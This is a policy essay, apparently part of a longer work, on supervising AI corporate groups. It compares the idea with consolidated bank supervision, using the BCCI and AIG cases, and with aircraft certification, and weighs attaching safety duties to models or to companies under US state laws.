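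These cases are also slow and expensive. BHP's liability judgment came ten years after the dam collapsed, and the court is due to begin considering compensation in April 2027, according to The Northern Miner's *BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling*. BHP has said that about 240,000 claimants have already received money in Brazil and will drop their English claims. *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026) reports that one investment firm provided €178 million to the claimants' lawyers and another has since put in hundreds of millions more. Investors willing to fund a £36 billion claim are unlikely to fund one over a missed safety test that injured nobody.

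Litigation may still reveal to outsiders what the frameworks leave out. In *Okpabi*, the claimants obtained parts of Shell's internal rules, which described who had to approve a decision before a subsidiary took it. A similar claim against an AI group could force it to disclose who approved a model's release, who objected, and whether anyone at the parent company had the power to stop it.

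## Could AI groups be supervised as a whole, as banking groups are?

A lawsuit can reveal who at a parent company approved a dangerous model, but only after the model has hurt someone. Bank supervisors can put such questions to a bank, its parent and its sister companies at any time. Under consolidated supervision, one authority oversees a financial group as a whole, in addition to the oversight of each company in it. Similar supervision of AI groups could cover the companies that safety frameworks and state laws mostly leave out, but banking's record shows that a group supervisor alone is not enough.

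### How banking came to supervise groups

In the 1960s and 1970s banks opened foreign offices quickly, but their supervisors had little power outside their own countries. After bank failures in West Germany and the United States in 1974, the central bank governors of the main industrial countries set up the Basel Committee to coordinate supervision. Its first agreement, in 1975, made a bank's home country and the countries that hosted its foreign offices jointly responsible for supervising those offices.

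Joint responsibility allowed each supervisor to leave a problem to the other. When Italy's Banco Ambrosiano failed in 1982, the Bank of Italy rescued the Italian business but refused to take responsibility for the group's Luxembourg subsidiary, and so did Luxembourg (Laifer, 1992, *Putting the Super Back in the Supervision of International Banking, Post-BCCI*). The next year the Committee asked home authorities to supervise banks on the basis of their worldwide business, but it made an exception for some groups in which a holding company owned separate banks in several countries.

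The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had that structure. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banks were companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the UK Parliament, the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman bank had 63 in 28. Other companies in the group ran a further 255 offices.

BCCI managed most of this from London. Luxembourg didn't supervise the group because BCCI did almost no banking there, and the Cayman Islands barely supervised any banks. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore another country's responsibility. Until the group's last years, different firms audited its two halves. By the time regulators closed most of BCCI in July 1991, fraud at the group had cost more than $4 billion. A Federal Reserve official, William Taylor, said that "no one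 country had a clear view" of BCCI's worldwide activities.

The structure is only part of the explanation, because a supervisor with the right information can still be reluctant to act on it. In the spring of 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, the Bank spent the next year trying to prevent BCCI's collapse and kept the problems from depositors. It also tentatively agreed to let BCCI split into three "separate" banks.

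### What changed after BCCI

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) require every international banking group to have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group. That authority should be able to block corporate structures that hinder supervision. A bank needs consent from both its home and host authorities before it opens abroad, and both must be able to gather information. If a group has no capable home supervisor, the host authority should keep the group out or supervise its local business itself.

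Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry into BCCI, similarly thought governments should outlaw group structures that deny supervisors a clear view of the business. In 1995 the EU told its members to refuse a bank a licence if its links with other companies prevented effective supervision.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law review article, argued that the new standards did little to improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. *International Banking*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, pointed out that cooperation between national supervisors was still voluntary. But the power to refuse entry let host countries put pressure on a group whose head office they couldn't inspect.

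BCCI arranged its companies to hide fraud, and no one has shown that an AI group has done the same. But AI regulators, like BCCI's, see only parts of a group, as Ofcom's split powers over X and the Grok app showed. A new EU law could let the European Commission keep a model off the European market unless an authority, probably an American one, supervised the developer's whole group.

### A supervisor for the top company

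In the United States, a company that controls an ordinary bank must register with the Federal Reserve, which then supervises the parent too. The EU's financial conglomerates directive, adopted in 2002, covers groups that combine insurance with banking or investment business. One supervisor acts as coordinator and examines the group's capital, risk concentrations and the dealings between its companies. Each regulated company keeps its own supervisor.

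Group supervision works better if someone at the top has to answer for the group. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), which supervisors from more than 90 jurisdictions have endorsed, include an optional power to set "fit and proper" standards for a parent's senior managers. Under the principles, large banks should also have a chief risk officer. If a bank removes that officer, it should generally tell the public, and it should discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

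An AI group could likewise name one officer at the parent who answers for frontier models anywhere in the group. At Alphabet, that person could stop a launch at Isomorphic Labs as well as at Google. The law would have to give the officer that power, or the group could appoint someone without it to take the blame. Making the officer's removal public would also help, because a chief executive could not then quietly replace an officer who kept refusing launches.

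### One list of the group's models

Bank supervisors collect figures for each bank alone and for the group together. This stops two companies in the group from counting the same capital as protection against their separate losses. Supervisors can also demand information relevant to the bank's risks from any company in the wider group, whatever its business.

The AI equivalent would be a group-wide register of frontier models. For each model, the parent would record which companies hold copies of the weights, which fine-tunes and distilled models they have made, which products use them, and who approved each release. SpaceX's register could list both Grok and Cursor's Composer models, although xAI's framework covers Grok but not Composer.

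A register could also expose double counting of tests. Suppose Wren launches a fine-tuned version of a base model and relies on Calder Lab's tests of the base model. The two entries would cite the same tests, and a supervisor could ask whether anyone had tested the fine-tuned version.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register that could be adapted to supervise AI groups as a whole. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each advanced model and what they knew about its abilities and risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. If sister companies counted as buyers, Wren would have to check too. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should apply when a business uses a model only internally, and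 a group might well describe Wren's use that way.

### Limits on what passes between affiliates

Sections 23A and 23B of the US Federal Reserve Act stop a group from using its bank as a source of cheap money. Section 23A generally limits a bank's loans to and certain other dealings with any one affiliate to 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, and those with all affiliates together to 20%. The affiliate must usually provide collateral worth at least as much as the loan. Section 23B requires terms at least as good for the bank as those it would get from an unrelated company.

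A numerical cap works for lending because a bank that lends $1 billion can lose roughly that much. It makes little sense for model weights, since an affiliate either has a complete copy or doesn't, and the lab can't be sure of getting every copy back. A better rule would let affiliates use the model through an online interface by default. An affiliate that needed the weights would have to protect them as well as the lab does and get the accountable officer's approval for the transfer.

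Section 23B would be easier to apply to AI. If Calder Lab gave Wren a model, it would have to require the same safeguards as it would from an unrelated customer. There would then be much less reason to argue over whether a sister company is a "third party" under California law, or whether Isomorphic is inside "Google". Some affiliates would have good reasons to want fewer safeguards, for example to study toxins while designing drugs. The Basel Committee lets supervisors exempt some dealings within a banking group if the exemption is consistent with sound management of the group's risks, and an AI rule could allow similar exemptions.

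The Committee also wants a bank's board to approve large or risky dealings with affiliates, with any directors who have a conflict of interest excluded from the decision. A similar rule would have been awkward for G42 because its Chief Responsible AI Officer also ran the subsidiary that built its models.

### The parent's duty of support

American bank regulators expect a parent company to be a "source of strength" for its bank, able to put money in if the bank gets into trouble. For years it was unclear whether regulators could require this. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve couldn't make MCorp, a Texas holding company, put funds into its failing banks. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling without deciding the question, and Congress wrote the duty into law in 2010.

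A lab inside a rich group is more likely to run short of time, staff or computing power for safety tests than to run out of money. An AI version could require the parent to supply whatever the lab's framework needs, and to keep doing so after a reorganisation. It could also make the parent pay compensation the lab can't afford, which would help injured people who couldn't prove that the parent itself had been careless.

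### Examining the rest of the group

The Basel Committee expects supervisors to review the main activities of a bank's parent and sister companies when those activities could seriously affect the bank. If they find a danger, they can limit what the group does or separate the bank from its affiliates.

In AI groups, inspecting the product divisions would often be most useful. Calder Lab may honestly report that it supplied a filter for questions about biological weapons, while only Wren's engineers know they have turned it off. An inspector with access to Wren could quickly find this out, but Illinois's auditors have no express right to an affiliate's records. The inspector would also need the power to make Wren turn the filter back on.

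### AIG had a group supervisor

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $85 billion to the insurance group AIG to prevent its collapse. Much of the trouble came from AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance against losses on loans and bonds. Officials at first blamed a regulatory gap. That account changed in March 2009, according to a report carried by LAist, when Scott Polakoff, the acting head of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), spoke at a Senate hearing. His agency had been responsible for the whole group, and he accepted that it bore some of the blame, according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*.

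The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, known as thrifts, and became AIG's group supervisor because AIG had opened one. The thrift had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's $1 trillion. In January 2007 the EU accepted the OTS as an equivalent supervisor under its conglomerates directive, but this gave the agency no new powers.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did examine the right unit of AIG, Financial Products, between April and July 2007, according to the agency's *Targeted Review* (2007). In March 2008 it wrote to AIG that the company's oversight of the unit lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity", as Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008) reported. Yet that August the OTS told the New York Fed it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash, according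 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The New York Fed disagreed, and AIG needed a rescue within weeks.

In *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), Finn, a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision, argues that Congress had told the agency to protect the thrift from the rest of the group, not to protect the economy from AIG. He also stresses that AIG's Financial Products unit was operating long before the agency began supervising AIG in 2000. That second point is weak, because he acknowledges that the unit sold most of its swaps between 2003 and 2005. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised AIG for choosing a weak regulator that hadn't understood its duty to oversee the whole company, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011).

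A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, disputes that AIG shows the need for consolidated supervision. AIG also got into difficulty by lending out securities that belonged to its insurers, which state regulators already supervised closely. The paper concludes that even heavily regulated companies run into trouble and that governments must let them fail. That is a fair reason not to expect too much of supervisors. But bankruptcy does little to remedy the harm once a company's model has helped someone make a weapon.

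Finn's first point matters most for AI. If a supervisor's legal duty were to check that the lab was well run, it could fulfil that duty and still ignore what Wren did with the model. Its duty would have to be to protect the public from the group's models, wherever in the group the danger arose. Its authority should also be based on the companies that build and control those models. The Commission's authority over Gemini is based mainly on Google Ireland, a much larger business than AIG's thrift but probably not where most decisions about the model are made.

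### Who has proposed this for AI?

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by the legal scholar Peter Wills, is the fullest argument for bank-style supervision of AI developers. It suggests banning companies from training models above a computing threshold unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. They could delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

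The proposal focuses on the developer, and Wills's summary does not mention affiliates. The abstract of *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples of developers to supervise. Meta is a parent company and Google DeepMind is not, so a supervisor of "Meta" could routinely examine Instagram, while a supervisor of "Google DeepMind" might have to argue for the authority to examine Chrome.

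Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills and adds detail about staffing. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important American bank holding companies. At that rate, six AI companies would need 90 to 120 supervisors, and the companies could pay for them through fees. Bennett doesn't discuss affiliates either, though the banking teams in his example supervised whole groups.

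A different model of financial regulation has more political support. Thomas (2026) proposed in April that the government regulate AI through a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. But FINRA's members are individual brokerage firms, not the groups that own them. If only the lab joined an AI version, its parent could remain outside. Google's support for such a body therefore doesn't commit Alphabet to group supervision.

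*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, which would at least make the company the starting point.

### How well does the comparison hold?

A supervisor can threaten to take away a bank's licence, but AI developers generally don't need one. Wills's ban on unsupervised training would create something close to a licence, and New York will soon require large developers to file a statement with its financial regulator before they operate there. Legislators could therefore close the legal gap easily enough if they wanted to.

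Banks also hold deposits that the government insures. In 1967 an American regulator told Congress that nobody normally worries about how a parent uses its subsidiary, but that insured savings gave the public a strong reason to care. Labs hold no insured savings, but the best argument for supervising their groups anyway is that the public already bears part of the risk without having agreed to. If a model contributed to a disaster that cost more than the group was worth, victims and taxpayers would bear the rest.

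Measurement is a harder problem. A supervisor can add up a banking group's loans and compare the total with its capital, but no one can add the biological risk of one model to the cyber risk of another. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, point out that a bank's old credit scorecard was a short, fixed list of factors that a supervisor could read. AI models change constantly and can answer the same question differently each time.

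Bennett argues that the lack of agreed measures makes flexible supervision more useful than fixed rules, because supervisors can examine how a company manages risk without measuring it. This is convincing for some of the tools, since a supervisor can find out who holds a model's weights, or whether Wren has turned off a filter, without measuring how dangerous the model is. It is less convincing when the supervisor has to decide whether to block a launch, because without an agreed limit the company can always reply that its own experts think the risk is acceptable.

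Bank supervisors also have generations of experience, and they still miss problems. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) starts from the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history. A new AI supervisor would know far less than those banks' supervisors did. Wills proposes starting by gathering information, so that officials learn the business before they have to make hard decisions. But they would be learning from the companies they supervised, many of which could offer them much higher salaries. Rotating supervisors between companies and delaying their moves into industry would reduce the risk of them becoming too friendly with the companies, but wouldn't remove it.

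### The cost to groups that mostly do something else

American law avoids much of this problem by generally barring industrial and retail companies from owning ordinary banks. The EU's conglomerates directive covers a group whose parent isn't a regulated financial company only if financial business makes up more than 40% of the group's balance sheet. AI labs have no such separation from other businesses. A frontier lab's sister companies may sell groceries, launch rockets or run taxis, and a supervisor with the right to question all of them could waste much of its own time and theirs.

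The Basel Committee's distinction between a "banking group" and the "wider group" offers a way to limit the burden of group-wide supervision. Supervisors apply their full standards to the banking group and check the wider group mainly for activities that could endanger the bank. An AI law could similarly apply its full rules only to companies that train frontier models, hold their weights or can change their safeguards. Waymo might only have to confirm once a year that none of these criteria applied to it. Wren would face the full rules because it fine-tunes the lab's models and can switch off a filter.

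Even the narrower group could be large. A supervisor that tried to repeat all of Microsoft's launch reviews, for example, would slow down many harmless products. It would do better to check a sample of the reviews and focus on products that remove or weaken the lab's safeguards.

Supervising whole groups might lead some of them to give up their labs. The insurer MetLife sold its bank's deposits and gave up its status as a bank holding company in 2013, largely to escape rules designed for banks. If an AI group sold its lab for similar reasons, the public would lose little as long as the lab remained under supervision. A licence-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would be more worrying, because a law that defined the group by control wouldn't apply to such a deal without a separate provision.

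## Should safety duties attach to the model instead of the company?

Rules for a whole group stop covering a model when the group sells it to an outsider. Legislators could avoid this by attaching safety duties to the model, so that whoever holds the weights or runs the model must meet them. If Calder Lab then handed a model to its sister company Wren, or to an outside buyer, the duties would stay the same. Duties attached to the company, however, can cover work that belongs to no single model, such as guarding secret training methods or vetting staff who could sabotage safety systems.

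An AI safety law needs a trigger that determines when it applies and duties that someone must carry out. California's SB 53 has a model-based trigger, 10^26 training operations, but its duties fall on the company that did the training. Most of the published debate concerns triggers. Making duties follow the weights from one holder to the next would go further than a model-based trigger, and New York briefly had a law that did this to a small extent.

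### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for "entity-based" regulation, in which features of the company trigger the rules. They first argue that training compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. No research had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

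In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed that bill, OpenAI released o1. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and from extra computation each time it answered a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at maths and coding, yet it almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. The example shows that a capable model could fall below the bill's compute threshold, though it doesn't establish that o1-mini was dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also says that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have become relatively more important.

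Training compute is also hard to count. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, restart failed runs, and abandon experiments that add nothing. A legislature has to decide which of these count, and two states could reach different totals for the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count teacher models and discarded work, because leaving them out would let developers hide much of the development process. Under any rule, regulators largely have to trust the figures developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

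A law could instead impose safety duties when a model has dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would reward developers for not looking for them. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Their premise that matters most for corporate groups is that risk comes from everything a developer does, not from each model separately. A thief could steal an algorithm and use it to train a new model. A company could quietly abolish the committee that checks for insider threats. Or it could own one model that is very good at acting independently but weak in biology, and a less capable one that can explain how to make a pathogen. Testing each model alone might not reveal what the two could do together.

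Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's mistakes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug riskier. The bank comparison fits a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but a model is more like a drug once the developer publishes its weights.

Regulating the company would also avoid many arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and report big decisions in between. Google and its regulator, for example, wouldn't need to agree whether a distilled version of Gemini was a separate model.

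### Whose spending counts?

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, a "covered frontier developer" is "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research is, roughly, work on models with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Spending on all such models counts toward the threshold, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by replacing one huge training run with several smaller ones.

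The sample doesn't combine affiliates' spending. Suppose Calder Lab spends $700 million on covered research, Wren spends $200 million, and a third subsidiary that runs the data centres spends $400 million. The group has spent $1.3 billion, but none of its companies is covered. If Calder instead pays $2 billion for the training directly, Calder is covered, but the lab may not be. The sample would reach a parent that SB 53 might miss, but coverage would depend on which company pays.

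Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to reach closely related companies, and they offer the wording only as an illustration. They answer concerns about evasion by citing doctrines that let courts look past artificial divisions, such as veil piercing and the tests for common control in banking. They expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

That is probably right about bad faith, but corporate groups also divide work for ordinary reasons. DeepMind Technologies was a separate company long before anyone proposed these laws. Veil piercing generally requires some abuse. An affiliate clause like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be simpler, if its drafters corrected the definition.

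### Why laws still start with the model

Few critics seem to have answered the Carnegie paper directly, but other work makes the opposing case. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it can be quantified and correlates with both capability and risk. Bullock and colleagues' *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) adds that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and so knows early whether the law will apply. The paper also acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

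*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published three weeks before the Carnegie paper, advises against "generic developer-level thresholds". A threshold based on company size could miss small companies, which can build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. It could also cover a huge company that is only experimenting with AI. The Carnegie trigger avoids covering such a company because it counts only spending on advanced AI, but it would still miss a company that built a dangerous model for $300 million.

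Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and they say they have no "very good answer" for the models behind the frontier. Cheaper training would weaken both spending and compute thresholds, because a developer would need less money and less compute. Companies also have an incentive to stay just below either threshold. In 2023, Toner and Fist compared compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

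Bommasani and colleagues recommend that, if legislators use compute at all, they use it only as a first filter. EU law partly works this way, because the European Commission can designate a model below the usual compute threshold as a systemic risk, taking account of its abilities or its number of business users.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants a federal testing body to write a definition based on capabilities and keep updating it. Safety duties would still attach to the model, but regulators would still need reliable tests.

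### How duties could travel with the weights

A regulator can't enforce duties on whoever holds a model without knowing who that is, so it would need something like the national register that Hadfield proposes. Hadfield and two colleagues first suggested it in 2023, with a threshold just above the size of GPT-4. They chose that level because governments knew little about larger models, not because they thought danger began there. A developer wouldn't have to pass any tests to register, and a buyer's software might check the registration each time it called the model online. For duties to pass to each new holder, the register would also have to record each transfer of the weights before it happened.

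Calder Lab could put the main conditions in Wren's licence. Wren would have to keep the filter for biological questions on, protect the weights to the lab's standard, report incidents, and impose the same terms on anyone it gave a copy to. A contract alone would be weak, because Calder controls both companies and could have the lab waive every term. The law would have to bind Wren directly and let only the regulator relax the conditions.

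The lab's safety assessment would accompany the weights and list the version the lab tested, the safeguards it relied on, and the changes that would make the results unreliable. Wren then couldn't turn off the filter and still cite the lab's tests. Fine-tuning is harder to plan for, since even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Wren would need to test the refusals again after each fine-tune, or pay the lab to do it.

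Each transfer also needs a named responsible party. Otherwise the lab and Wren could each assume that the other was watching for incidents, much as Italy and Luxembourg did with Banco Ambrosiano's subsidiary. A workable rule would keep the lab responsible until Wren accepted the duties in the register. Even then, the lab would remain answerable for faults in its original training and testing, because Wren may have no way to find them.

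New York's first version of the RAISE Act contained a narrow rule of this kind. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the "large developer". The rule wouldn't have covered an ordinary licence to Wren, because the lab would still own the model.

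The rule never took effect, because the New York State Legislature left it out of the March 2026 amendment that replaced the whole text.

### The comparison with aircraft

Aviation law already imposes safety duties that stay with a product when it is sold. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design once the manufacturer shows that the design meets safety standards. Each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which passes to the buyer with the aircraft. The current owner or operator must keep the aircraft airworthy, while the holder of the type certificate must still report certain faults. If the FAA finds a dangerous defect, it can issue a directive that binds everyone who operates that type of aircraft.

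The system also generally requires a business to get a supplemental type certificate before making a major change to someone else's design. An AI version could let Wren rely on the lab's assessment of the original model but require separate approval for a substantial fine-tune.

Relying on an earlier approval has risks, because a change that looks modest beside the original product can still make it unsafe. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified under an amended version of a 1967 type certificate. Regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people in total. In both crashes, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

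The comparison with aircraft fails mainly because models are easy to copy. A company can copy a model's weights in hours and hide them on a private server, while an airline can't duplicate an aircraft overnight and regulators can usually find the aircraft they want to ground. A developer can also train a student model on a stronger model's answers, whereas a rival can't build an equivalent aircraft by watching one fly.

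Aircraft inspectors also have agreed standards for strength, fire and engine failure, while AI developers have no comparable standard for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Even aviation, the best-known example of product certification, regulates companies as well as products. Airlines need certificates to operate, and manufacturers need approval for their production systems.

### The same three cases under each design

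Suppose Calder Lab gives Wren the weights of a covered model. If duties attach to the model, Wren must protect the weights and keep the safeguards on from the first day. If duties attach to the company, whether Wren has them depends on how the law defines "company". A definition that includes the whole group would cover Wren, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would do so only if Wren itself spends more than $1 billion.

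The designs differ more if Calder then sells Wren to a school textbook publisher that does no AI research. Company-based duties would end with the sale even though Wren would still have the weights, while duties attached to the model would continue. Those duties would also follow a model through a licence-and-hire deal, but they wouldn't cover the know-how that departing staff took with them.

Distillation is a reason to attach safety duties to the company. If Calder Lab trains a small student model on the covered model's answers, the student has its own weights, and duties attached to the original model don't automatically apply to it. If the duties covered the company, Calder Lab would have to report dangerous abilities in the student however small it was.

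A model-based law could explicitly cover distilled models, as New York's first version did. It included a student model with capabilities similar to a frontier model's if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). At a rough 2024 price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, a student trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations would have cost about $1.2 million, so the law would not have covered it. If the developer also had to count 2 × 10^25 operations for generating the teacher model's answers, the total would have been about $21 million and the law would have applied. New York dropped distilled models from the law in the March amendment.

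Neither model-based nor company-based duties work well when an outsider distils a model without permission. The outsider won't register the student model, and its origin may be hard to prove. Company-based duties apply only if the outsider is large enough to be covered.

Publishing a model's weights causes the most trouble for both model-based duties and a model register. Duties attached to the model would in theory bind everyone who downloaded it, including students and hobbyists whom no regulator could supervise. A register could still cover cloud companies and businesses that sold products built on the model. They would have to stop if the regulator suspended the model's registration, but a criminal with a private copy could keep using it.

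If duties attach to the company, the developer is responsible for the decision to publish a model, but the law has little control over how others use it afterward. A covered company that downloads the model, as SpaceX's subsidiary Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, would have duties because of its group's size, while a small start-up using the same weights would have none. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry about the effect on personal liberty. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

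Either kind of law would therefore have most of its effect before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It could require the developer to test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away and no outside filters.

### How state laws mix the two

The American state laws already combine model-based and company-based rules. New York's is the clearest example.

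| Rule in New York | What it follows |
|---|---|
| Definition of a frontier developer | The model: more than 10^26 training operations |
| Definition of a large frontier developer | The company: its revenue, including affiliates' |
| Transparency report | The model: each new or substantially modified version that the developer deploys |
| Safety framework | The company, but only for its frontier models |
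| Disclosure statement | The company, with a new filing when ownership of a model changes |
| Daily penalty for having no current statement | Anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" |

California has the first four rules, and Illinois has versions of all six. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar hybrid, in which a model triggers duties that cover the company's wider activities, and call it a sensible intermediate step. New York's framework requirement includes internal governance and the protection of unreleased weights from insiders, but it doesn't expressly cover algorithmic secrets. If a thief stole Calder Lab's method for training models cheaply but not its weights, the lab might not have broken any promise the law required it to make.

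Another gap is that Illinois law encourages but doesn't require developers to report safety incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold. A distilled model could therefore cause a serious incident that its developer has no duty to report under that law.

New York's original definition of a large developer was closer to the Carnegie proposal, because it depended on spending more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. That brought affiliates into the calculation, but revenue is a weaker measure of how much advanced AI work a company does. The draft Great American AI Act would use revenue, including affiliates' revenue, even to decide who is an ordinary frontier developer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft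 Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. An independent start-up could then train a very powerful model and have no duties as a frontier developer until it began to earn money.

New York could address much of the sister-company problem with a fairly short amendment. It could bring back the 2025 transfer rule, extend it to any business that receives a copy of the weights, and require that business to keep the safeguards the developer's assessment relied on. Wren would then have its own duties, whoever owned it. Algorithmic secrets would need a separate duty on the company, because a duty attached to the weights would not cover a stolen training method.
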